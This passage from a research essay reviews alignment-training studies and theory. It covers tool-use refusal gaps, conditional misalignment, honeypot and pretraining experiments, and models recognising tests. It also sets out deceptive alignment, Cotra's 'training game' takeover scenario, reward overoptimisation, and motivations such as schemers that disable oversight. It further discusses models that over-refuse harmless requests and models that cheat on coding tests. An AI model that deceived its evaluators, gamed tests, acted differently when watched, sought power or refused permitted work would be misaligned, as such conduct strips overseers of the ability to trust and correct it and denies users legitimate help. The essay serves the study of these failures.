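Kutasov and colleagues then tested variety directly by training an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 with reinforcement learning on chats in which a user makes a harmful request. In some runs, they added tool definitions to some of the chats and made the system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) longer and more varied. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. The models trained on the more varied mixture improved faster on the honeypots, by an amount the researchers describe as small but significant.

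This comparison is unusually clean because the requests stayed the same. But the tools and system prompts changed together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. It suggests that a model can behave differently just because tools are present, and that developers can reduce this effect without building realistic agentic tasks.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) also measured the gap between chat and tool use, in seven small open-weight models from several developers. Each model had a web address and a tool that could fetch the page. When the user asked for a summary, the models called the tool at least 95 per cent of the time. When the user asked for help with something harmful, the rate ranged from 8 to 90 per cent, depending on the model. In about a third of the calls made in response to harmful requests, the model fetched the page while telling the user that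 it wouldn't help.

They also fine-tuned models to refuse the same harmful requests in plain text, without any training on tool calls. In three cases this reduced harmful calls, though it did not eliminate them, and left ordinary tool use intact. Chat training therefore transfers partly to tool use, at least in some models. The evidence is thin, because each result comes from one training run, and fetching a page does less damage than most things an agent could do. The model with the 8 per cent rate seldom used the tool, but it was still unsafe because it answered most of the harmful requests from memory.

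*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its tool calls. In some cases, models used tools to carry out up to 66 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so something besides the weakened signal must be involved.

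The gap also appears in larger models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that giving tools to models that accept both images and text raised their rate of failing to refuse by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, but its rate still rose from 13.6 to 18.1 per cent with them. These comparisons changed the setting but not the training, so they can't show that a lack of agentic safety training caused the difference.

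### Good behaviour that depends on the context

Adding ordinary chats to a model's training can make it pass ordinary chat tests but still leave it misaligned elsewhere. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this with models they had deliberately damaged. Earlier work had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

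The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless chats. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. Even when 90 per cent of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 per cent. But when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, models trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2 per cent for GPT-4.1.

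The cue can also be an everyday topic. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes that were normal except for the fish recipes, which contained poison. When 20 per cent of the recipes were for fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

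Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code first and good chats afterwards, as a developer might to repair a model. After 10,000 chats, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, while 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned with the Python instruction. They report this as a tenfold difference, but 0.41 per cent of the roughly 2,400 answers in each condition is only about ten answers. The repair clearly removed most of the misalignment, but how much remained is uncertain.

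They note that in 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues found this kind of context-dependent misalignment in a model whose later training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly.

The researchers put the bad examples in themselves, so these models don't show correct feedback producing a wrong objective, but the way the repair worked is still relevant. The good chats covered the situations in the standard test, and the model learned to behave well there. A developer who used only that test would have concluded that the chats had fixed the model, even in the mixtures where more than a fifth of its answers were misaligned when the context looked like code.

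### A few unlike examples or many similar ones

When a model fails a honeypot test, the obvious response is to train it on more honeypots, and Kutasov and colleagues tried this first. They had Claude generate scenarios much like the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, totalling about 30 million tokens (words or parts of words). Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced its average misalignment rate on three kinds of honeypot from 22 to 15 per cent. This improvement was small, given that the training scenarios closely resembled the tests and every transcript showed the right action.

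They then generated new responses while giving the model an extra instruction to care about honesty, openness and human oversight, and removed this instruction before training. These responses again avoided the bait, but more of them also discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

Another dataset was very different from the tests. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model replies thoughtfully. The model has no unethical action of its own to take. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the improved honeypots.

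| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, right action | about 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, right action with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

The last row complicates the case for variety. Claude wrote each response in the advice data, then rewrote it with access to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewrite, the advice data barely helped, even though its situations were just as different from the tests. The 28-fold reduction in tokens therefore can't be due only to using situations that differ from the tests. Much of it must come from the content of the responses,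 and the honeypot responses were not rewritten in the same way.

One possible explanation for why reasons help is that they can distinguish between rules that lead to the same action. "Don't take the bait in scenarios like this" and "be honest and accept oversight" lead to the same action in every honeypot, so the action alone can't separate them. But the loss in this kind of fine-tuning covers every word of the response, including the explanation. If the two rules predict different explanations, training can favour one over the other. Kutasov and colleagues turned off the model's private reasoning in these datasets, so these explanations are the ones it gives to the user. A model could still learn to produce good explanations without acting on them, but the fall in the honeypot rate suggests that this one mostly acted on them.

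The advice data had a clearer advantage on a broader automated assessment that covers many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of the models trained on either set of honeypots. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. The two Claude models also differ in other ways, so the experimental models are better evidence.

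Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, varied the tests used to choose a training method. Each AI agent, acting as a researcher, proposed a way to reduce a failure such as deception, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, saw the model's scores on several benchmarks and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions. For all ten failures studied, when the agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once, the model trained with the top-ranked method also scored better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not used.

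The result was different when the agents could see only one benchmark. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading, the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2.0 per cent on one and widened it by 11.9 per cent on the other.

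Chen and colleagues repeated this with three benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. A separate team of agents worked on each benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the other two was close to zero. One easy way to raise a score on these benchmarks is to make the model refuse more requests of every kind. The experimenters rejected methods that did this. On one benchmark, the rejected methods had closed 95.2 per cent of the gap, while the accepted ones had closed 43.1 per cent. After one rejected method was applied, the model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests.

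"Refuse" is a proxy objective in the same sense as "go to the corner", and harmless requests are the cases that distinguish it from the intended objective. The experiment concerns the variety of the measures used to select a method rather than the variety of the training examples. But selection has the same weakness in both cases, since it can't remove a shortcut that every measure rewards.

More varied training data does not always help. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained guard models, which read another model's output and flag misbehaviour. Adding more diverse safety data reliably improved their detection of scheming, but had little effect or a negative one on their detection of some other kinds of failure. This evidence is indirect, because detecting misbehaviour is a different task from behaving well. Still, both this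 result and the jailbreak experiment suggest that developers can't easily predict which additional data will help with which failure.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

If models fall back on pretraining when their safety training has a gap, developers could try to change what they learn in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. For some models, they removed most discussion of AI. For others, they added synthetic news stories, research papers, film plots and other documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and acted either well or badly. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the data.

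The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The researchers had generated the documents from 2,671 of these scenarios and held back the other 1,503.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
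| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

On questions with no matching documents, the documents about aligned AIs worked equally well, while those about misaligned AIs had no effect. All the models then went through the same further training on conversations and preferences. When they were afterwards instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

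These effects are large, but the held-back questions closely resemble the others. The same model wrote both sets, in the same two-option format and on similar themes. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are too weak for agentic tests and that they did not use the kind of reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports some of the missing tests. The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about misaligned AIs. A third copy got no additional documents. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't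 hide the effect of the documents.

On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On seven more realistic chat tests, that order mostly disappeared. The model trained on documents about good AIs and the model trained on documents about bad AIs had similar scores on five tests. The one trained on bad AIs did better on another, and the one trained on good AIs did better only on the blackmail test. On every chat test, both scored at least as well as the model trained without additional documents.

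That last result doesn't fit well with the idea that models simply imitate the AIs described in their training documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may make the topic more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behave.

The three models' average scores on agentic tests did not differ significantly. One set of tests consisted of coding problems that the models could pass only by cheating. Another set, from a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming.

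The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both found an effect on questions close to the documents, and only OpenAI tested far from them. OpenAI's result doesn't rule out an effect of documents on agentic behaviour, because Kutasov and colleagues found one with a similar quantity of text. They trained a model on more than 300 million tokens of documents about Claude's constitution, including some fiction, and its blackmail rate fell from over 60 per cent to 25 per cent. With a greater emphasis on positive stories, the rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a smaller model, the improvement from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

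The amount of text therefore doesn't explain the difference. The content of the documents may explain it, since Anthropic's describe the principles and character of one named AI, while OpenAI's show various AIs making single choices. The later training may also explain it, since Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this experiment was about avoiding harm, which could reinforce what the documents taught, while OpenAI's was about mathematics and code. Testing either explanation would require changing only the documents or only the later training.

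### When the model recognises the test

All of these results rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, which is doubtful if the model can tell the two apart. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of the situations that it takes to be real and never in those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises a quarter of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 15 per cent. If further training teaches it to recognise 90 per cent of them but doesn't change its behaviour in use, the measured rate falls to 2 per cent.

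Training on test-like scenarios could easily teach a model to behave well specifically in situations that look like tests. The rule "behave well in anything that looks like a honeypot" fits every honeypot in the training data, and the cases that would distinguish it from "behave well everywhere" come up in real use. This can happen without the model deceiving anyone, since it only has to learn that contrived scenarios call for caution.

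*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes two ways to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers can search the model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested, or they can show it transcripts and ask it to distinguish tests from real use. The first method misses recognition that the model doesn't mention, and the second measures an ability that the model may not use unprompted. Some recognition may be unavoidable, according to the study, because many of the tests involve high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test.

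*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Hua and others in which altering a model's internal activity made it behave more as it would in real use. As a partial check, researchers can compare the misalignment rate with and without the alteration.

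The studies of alignment training differ in how well they account for models recognising tests. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it, but they could still have recognised it as artificial. OpenAI did not control for recognition, and says that documents about alignment might make models better at noticing tests instead of better aligned. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. This is the most direct safeguard in the three studies, although it depends on how well they could measure awareness.

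Recognizing the tests could account for part of the improvement from training on honeypots, because those scenarios look like the tests. It is a less plausible explanation for the effect of advice to users, which contains nothing that resembles a honeypot. It also doesn't explain why models refuse less often when they have tools, unless tools make a situation seem more real. In that case, the chat results were the misleading ones.

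### More training on the same data

Several of the studies also varied the amount of training while keeping the type of training roughly the same. More training usually improved results on tests close to the training data. When Kutasov and colleagues tripled the number of honeypots with ethical reasoning, the misalignment rate fell from about 3 to about 1 per cent. In training on documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, but the smaller collections were not random samples of the larger ones and may have differed in content.

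In other experiments, adding more training data helped much less. Tice and colleagues included 500 million tokens of documents about aligned AIs in the last 1 per cent of a base model's training, and the misalignment rate after all later training was 15.2 per cent. When they spread about ten times as many of these tokens throughout training, the rate was 13.2 per cent. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, methods with larger training sets did not score higher.

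Chen and colleagues also applied their approach to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. An automated researcher found a set of about 2,400 examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace most of that training, because the early version had already received some alignment training, the score covers only ten failures, and the automated researcher had been optimising that same score.

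Chen and colleagues also tested whether optimising harder for the benchmarks made models safer. For two failures, they took the agents' methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking and gave the trained models an open-ended audit, in which another AI tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns. Lower audit scores are safer. For deception, the score fell from 8.1 for a method near the bottom to 5.4 for one in the middle, and the winning method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the safety gain came from reaching a decent benchmark score, and raising that score further added little or nothing that the audit could detect. With only four methods for each failure, the researchers can't tell whether the gains had stopped or only slowed down. They also suggest that small models trained for half an hour may have had little room to improve further.

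OpenAI's study contains a partial exception. On every chat test except blackmail, the models became more aligned as reinforcement learning went on, although this training included no safety examples. In tests unlike the documents, the additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect than which documents the model was trained on. The post doesn't establish why. Better reasoning may make a model better at understanding what its users want, or at working out which answer will score well on a test.

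None of these experiments measures residual loss, so they can't separate its effect from that of limited diversity. The maze experiments did so by training for longer on a fixed share of distinguishing mazes. In most of the language-model studies, larger datasets also mean more updates to the network, and different kinds of data also differ in the quality of their responses. The experiment with tool definitions comes closest to changing only the variety of the data, and that change had a small effect. A closer equivalent of the maze experiments would vary only the share of agentic scenarios, keeping the number of updates and the way the responses are written the same.

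## Would perfect training produce the intended objective?

More varied data and longer training bring a system closer to the best possible score. For alignment, this is only worth doing if a system with that score would pursue the intended objective, and several researchers doubt that it would. A capable system might score perfectly as a means to some other end, or the score might reward the wrong behaviour. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks a perfect score is the wrong thing to aim for in any case.

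### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible that enough training in diverse environments will force a system to represent the training objective fully. The system could adopt this objective as its own goal, or it could learn it only as a fact about its situation and go on pursuing something else. In the second case, if the system expects training to change it whenever it scores badly, it has a reason to score well until that threat has passed, a situation known as deceptive alignment.

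In their example, a robot moves around a three-by-three grid. The designers reward it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Training can change the robot after each of the first two episodes but not later, and the robot knows this. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B in the remaining episodes, it reaches B three times. With this second plan, it has zero regret in both training episodes, so nothing in its score would lead training to correct its goal.

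The argument assumes that the robot has a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights, understands something about what training selects for, and expects the threat of modification to end. A robot that cared only about the current episode would go straight to B, and training would correct it. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear when training would encourage longer-term goals. They think this is most plausible when good performance requires planning across episodes.

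They also consider whether long training would favour deception over adopting the right goal. Once a system serves the training objective perfectly for strategic reasons, its own goal has almost no effect on its outputs, so training does little to change that goal. Most goals that fit the training data are wrong, so a goal that becomes fixed in this way is probably wrong too. But a deceptive system has to use computation to look for chances to defect, so a penalty on computation time would put it at a disadvantage. They call their analysis speculative.

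Hubinger later claimed that deception can't occur in the limit of infinite data, because a deceptive system must misbehave on some data point, where its loss would not be optimal. Wentworth objected that such a point can be rare in training but common in use. A deceptive system can then count as near-optimal, just as a corner-seeking mouse can when mazes that distinguish its goal from the intended one are rare enough. A system with zero residual loss can't defect in training in ways that lose reward, but it can still defect in cases that never occur there.

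Hubinger's claim is true under his definition, which includes the data a system encounters in use, but developers can't train on those data before release. Some cases may be impossible to include in training at all. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. A system could wait to pursue a different objective until it saw the factors, and no training set could include them until somebody computed them.

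Reducing the residual loss removes systems that are bad at deceiving. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a system trying to serve both its own goal and the training objective would be unstable, because it would keep losing reward. As it became more competent, it would either adopt the right goal or deceive consistently. When training penalizes a defection, the update might correct the system's goal, or it might only improve the system's planning so that it makes no more detectable mistakes.

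### Errors in the feedback

Deception is a problem even if every reward is correct. If some rewards are wrong, a system can also learn the wrong objective just by learning what was rewarded.

Random rating mistakes do little harm when there is plenty of data. If raters pick the worse of two answers 10 per cent of the time at random, the better answer still wins 90 per cent of the comparisons, and the best policy stays the same. But suppose raters consistently prefer a flattering falsehood to an unwelcome truth on 10 per cent of questions. The best-scoring policy then flatters on those questions, and an honest system has a residual loss. With more comparisons from the same raters, the system only learns more reliably when to flatter.

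Jacob Hilton, who proposed defining outer alignment only over the training distribution, was concerned with errors that make an unaligned policy score best. He argued that errors are especially worrying when they arise because a task is too hard for people to judge, since these errors reward deceiving the evaluator and get worse as models become more capable. Developers can fix more ordinary mistakes in a small data set by scrutinising every item, but if they need a large one, they have to delegate the work to many people, check its quality and guard against sabotage. Covering more kinds of situation can therefore make the feedback less reliable.

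In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) applies this concern to a much more capable system. She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex to do all the computer work of a human scientist. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people, and finally to earn rewards on a wide variety of tasks, many of which people judge. These tasks include machine learning research and conversations with people. Alex therefore learns how its training works and which mistakes its evaluators tend to make.

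Cotra argues that Alex would learn to "play the training game", making its behaviour look as desirable as possible and knowingly disregarding the designers' intentions whenever they conflict with reward. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably have received more reward by hiding this. In a modern company, it might reduce a supply chain's daily running costs while making it more vulnerable to rare crises, and evaluators would notice only the savings.

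She considers remedies such as better evaluators, more diverse tasks and tests that tempt the model to misbehave. She expects them to make Alex behave well in everyday situations, but thinks they would only change how it plays the game. Alex would earn reward by manipulating the more thoughtful evaluators and by judging how likely a situation is to be a test. If even a few training situations remain in which Alex can see that dishonesty earns more reward, playing the game earns more than honesty does. If the developers remove all of them, honesty earns only as much as playing the game.

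One reply is that honesty may be a simpler or more natural strategy, so training might find it first and keep it despite a slightly lower reward. Cotra thinks it would be dangerous to rely on this, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce a transformative system yet too weak to move away from a strategy that consistently earns less. The small experiments make the reply more credible than she allows, because training sometimes kept a simpler solution that had a higher loss. But the simpler solution for the mouse was to go to the corner, while for the transformers that learned regression it was the more general rule. Someone would still have to show that honesty is the simpler strategy for a system like Alex.

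Cotra also assumes that the company races to build the most powerful model it can and makes only basic safety efforts. She adopted these assumptions to isolate the problem, not because she thought they were necessarily correct.

### When a better score makes the result worse

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the policy to score highly on that model. The reward model is imperfect, so a policy that optimises hard enough can find answers that the model overrates, a problem called over-optimisation.

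Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its judgements, optimised policies against those, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

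where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the starting model. The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the reward model and of its training set. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log d = α/β. According to the formula, then, the whole gain is gone once the divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. If α is three times β, the peak comes at a divergence of about 55 and the gain disappears at about 403.

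Penalizing divergence raised the policy's score from the imperfect reward model at a given divergence, but didn't measurably improve its gold score there. Larger policies performed better overall, but their gold scores peaked at a similar divergence to smaller policies'.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on people's comparisons. The same formula fitted the results well when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

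How far a developer can safely optimise depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true reward among possible responses, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt.

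Both limits arise because exceptional responses are hard to find. The best of N random draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log N) above the average. A policy with divergence K can pick roughly the best of eᴷ responses, which gives the first limit. But M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data provide no information about the rest. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation can't gain much and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. More data raise the maximum gain very slowly. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about a fifth.

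The model assumes that each response's reward is independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models, however, generalise to new responses. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained much smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its judgements. A curve of this form still explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

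These experiments involve two residual losses. Reducing the reward model's loss in predicting the gold judgements helps, but reducing the policy's shortfall on the reward model's score helps only up to a point and then does harm. Even a reward model that predicted the judgements perfectly would reproduce any systematic errors in them.

### Turner's objection

One strategy for alignment is to write an objective that captures what people want and then train a system to care only about that objective. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner argues that both steps are unnecessary and may be harder than alignment itself.

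His argument starts with what a reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient method, after the system takes action a in state s, its weights θ change by

Δθ = η × R × ∇ log π(a|s)

where η is a small constant and R is the reward that followed. The last factor is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the action more likely, and the reward determines how far they move. The update therefore strengthens the computations that led to the action. If a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it may become better at recognising rubbish and more inclined to pick it up. Nothing in the formula requires the robot to represent the reward or to want it. Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue.

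Turner also thinks that a system that cared only about its score would be dangerous. Suppose designers who want an AI to make diamonds train it to care about how many diamonds an expert would expect its plans to produce. The AI then has a reason to look for plans that fool the expert, so the designers have to make the evaluation impossible to fool. Turner is 95 per cent confident that objectives of this kind will always have inputs that score highly for irrelevant reasons. An AI that cared about diamonds themselves would have no reason to search for those inputs. He adds that people did not acquire their values by learning to care about a perfect evaluation.

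If he is right, training doesn't need to reach zero loss on a perfect objective. A mouse that takes slightly wasteful routes to the cheese has some regret, but it still has the right aim. A reward can also teach useful behaviour without describing the final goal, as when designers reward the mouse for each step towards the cheese.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply by the writer Gwern, who argues that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. For example, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of the world may choose actions because it predicts they will lead to reward. Turner has since accepted a related point, that language models learn the concept of reward in pretraining, so reinforcement learning could strengthen any existing tendency to seek it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts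 that it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary reinforcement learning. Models often find unintended solutions, such as writing a program that only outputs the answers a test expects, but he distinguishes this from reward-seeking.

Another objection is that training keeps changing any policy that sometimes finds a way to get more reward, so only reward-maximising behaviour can remain at zero loss. Turner replies that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching something red when every door in training is red. This is a good answer when the rewards are correct throughout training. But if a plan that fools the expert earns more than a plan that makes diamonds, caring about diamonds no longer always accompanies the highest reward, so training to zero loss would rule it out.

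Turner's hope therefore depends partly on imperfect training. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy typically assume that the system tries every action in every situation many times. He points out that real systems don't explore this thoroughly, so they may never discover the behaviour that an incorrect reward would have reinforced.

### Which motivations training selects

Turner's approach would require developers to predict which motivations a given reward will strengthen. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have proposed the behavioural selection model to make such predictions. It considers "cognitive patterns", the parts of a system's thinking that drive its actions. Some patterns lead to actions that make training more likely to preserve those patterns. The model predicts that the patterns that do this best are more likely to control the system's behaviour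 after release.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes several motivations that could do equally well.

| Motivation | What it aims for | Likely behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence after training, for its own sake | Finds new ways to get it as they become available |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that influence after training would serve | Seeks power, for example by disabling oversight |
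| Kludge | A mixture of things that led to reward in training, such as flattering users | Is unlikely to pursue very unfamiliar strategies competently |

If there is a single best way to behave in training, all of these motivations produce it. A model that cheats on a coding test could therefore have any of them, and the cheating alone doesn't show how dangerous it would be with more power.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model could plausibly learn to want reward because it is a simple goal and leads to good training scores without unnecessary reasoning. A schemer, by contrast, has to work out that a good score will help with some distant goal. The same argument makes other goals closely tied to selection plausible too.

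The table does not include the intended objective. If training sometimes rewards cheating, a system that never cheats scores below all three objectives listed, and perfect selection would remove it. Weaker selection might leave the intended objective, but it might also leave a rougher mixture of drives that each worked well enough in training. Human evolution left such a mixture. Some people seek status more than others, and some are more curious or more willing to take risks. These traits all helped some of our ancestors, but they lead to very different behaviour today.

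The model also leaves out a system's reflection on its own motivations, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that this reflection might be the main influence on them. Motivations could also change after release, as AI systems gain better memory and ways to communicate with one another.

Anthropic proposes a different account, the persona selection model. It treats a language model as an author who can write many characters, and the assistant that users talk to as one of them. If this is right, motivations may come in combinations familiar from human writing. This would fit emergent misalignment, since a character who secretly writes insecure code might also be malicious in other ways. Reducing the loss on a few bad examples could then cause harm in very different situations.

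It is hard to decide between these accounts with existing evidence. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* points out that current research mostly catalogues what models do on sampled prompts, which can't distinguish between motivations that lead to the same behaviour on those prompts. It calls for evidence from inside the models and for experiments in which different motivations would lead to different behaviour.

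### When lower residual loss helps

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 96 per cent of the mouse's training mazes. In another 3 per cent it is elsewhere, and the reward is correct. In the last 1 per cent it is also elsewhere, but a bug gives the reward for reaching the corner and nothing for reaching the cheese. The mazes with the bug have blue walls, so the mouse can recognise them. Ignoring the small loss of reward from longer routes, the mouse loses a reward of 1 for each mistake.

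| Mouse | Average regret in training |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 3% |
| Always goes to the cheese | 1% |
| Goes to the cheese, except in mazes with blue walls | 0% |
| Goes wherever the reward is until release, then pursues another goal | 0% |

If training tolerates an average regret of 3 per cent or more, it could produce any of these mice. Lowering the tolerance to between 1 and 3 per cent helps, because it rules out the corner-seeker but not the cheese-seeker. Lowering it below 1 per cent does harm, because it rules out the cheese-seeker too. No tolerance is low enough to rule out the deceptive mouse. If the bug affected 3 per cent of the mazes and only 1 per cent had the cheese elsewhere with a correct reward, the cheese-seeker would be ruled out first, and lower loss would never favour it over the corner-seeker. If the cheese were always in the corner, lower loss would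 not help choose between the two.

In practice, developers don't know how often their feedback is wrong, so they can't calculate when to stop training. Gao and colleagues could find the peak only because they had a gold model to check against. The damage from training past that point also depends on what the mouse has learned from the bug. If it has learned an exception for blue walls, it will make mistakes only in mazes that have them, but if it has learned to go wherever it expects a reward, its aim has changed in every maze.

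## Which shortfalls change a system's aim, and which only add mistakes?

A mouse with the wrong aim can score as well in training as one that only makes mistakes. Suppose two such mice each miss the cheese in 10 per cent of training mazes, one because it always runs to the corner and the other because it sometimes gets lost on the way to the cheese. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90 per cent of mazes after training, the first mouse will fail in 90 per cent of them, while the second will still fail in only 10 per cent.

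### Benign and malign failures

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew a similar distinction for much more capable systems. In a benign failure, a system performs badly because it can't handle a new kind of situation. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit the weakness as they would a security flaw. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues an unintended goal.

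Benign failures, as Christiano uses the term, can still cause harm, since an incompetent system can do as much damage as an incompetent person in the same position. But they don't systematically work against what people value, and he thought preventing them all was neither necessary nor possible. He thought malign failures were less likely, and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case.

He was hopeful partly because gradient descent can make part of a network intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. Any competence that a system later misuses must therefore already be active in training, where developers could in principle look for it. The corner-seeking mouse, for example, learned to run efficiently to the corner in the common mazes. The same argument suggests that rare cases alone are more likely to leave a system clumsy than to give it a new aim. The aim goes wrong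 when the system applies a competent habit from the common cases in the rare ones.

The line between a mistake and a wrong aim isn't always sharp. In Christiano's example, a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies those predicted preferences. A small error in the prediction is a failure of competence. But the search tends to select strategies that exploit the error, so the result can work against the person just as a wrong aim would.

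Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a broader doubt in a comment on Hubinger's 2020 definitions. Those definitions separate whether a system's apparent goal is still right outside training from how well the system pursues it. Shah preferred to separate the two less, because he expected performance to rise smoothly with more computation, data and model capacity, without a clear divide between having the right goal and pursuing it well.

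Whether a shortfall changes the aim or only adds mistakes also depends on how one describes the system, because under Hubinger's definitions one infers the goal from behaviour. If a mouse reaches the cheese in most mazes and the corner in the rest, one can say that it has the right goal and makes mistakes, or that it has a mixed goal and makes none. The pattern of its failures can help somewhat in choosing between these descriptions. If the mouse takes efficient routes to the same wrong place, that suggests a goal, while wandering suggests mistakes.

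### Bias and variance

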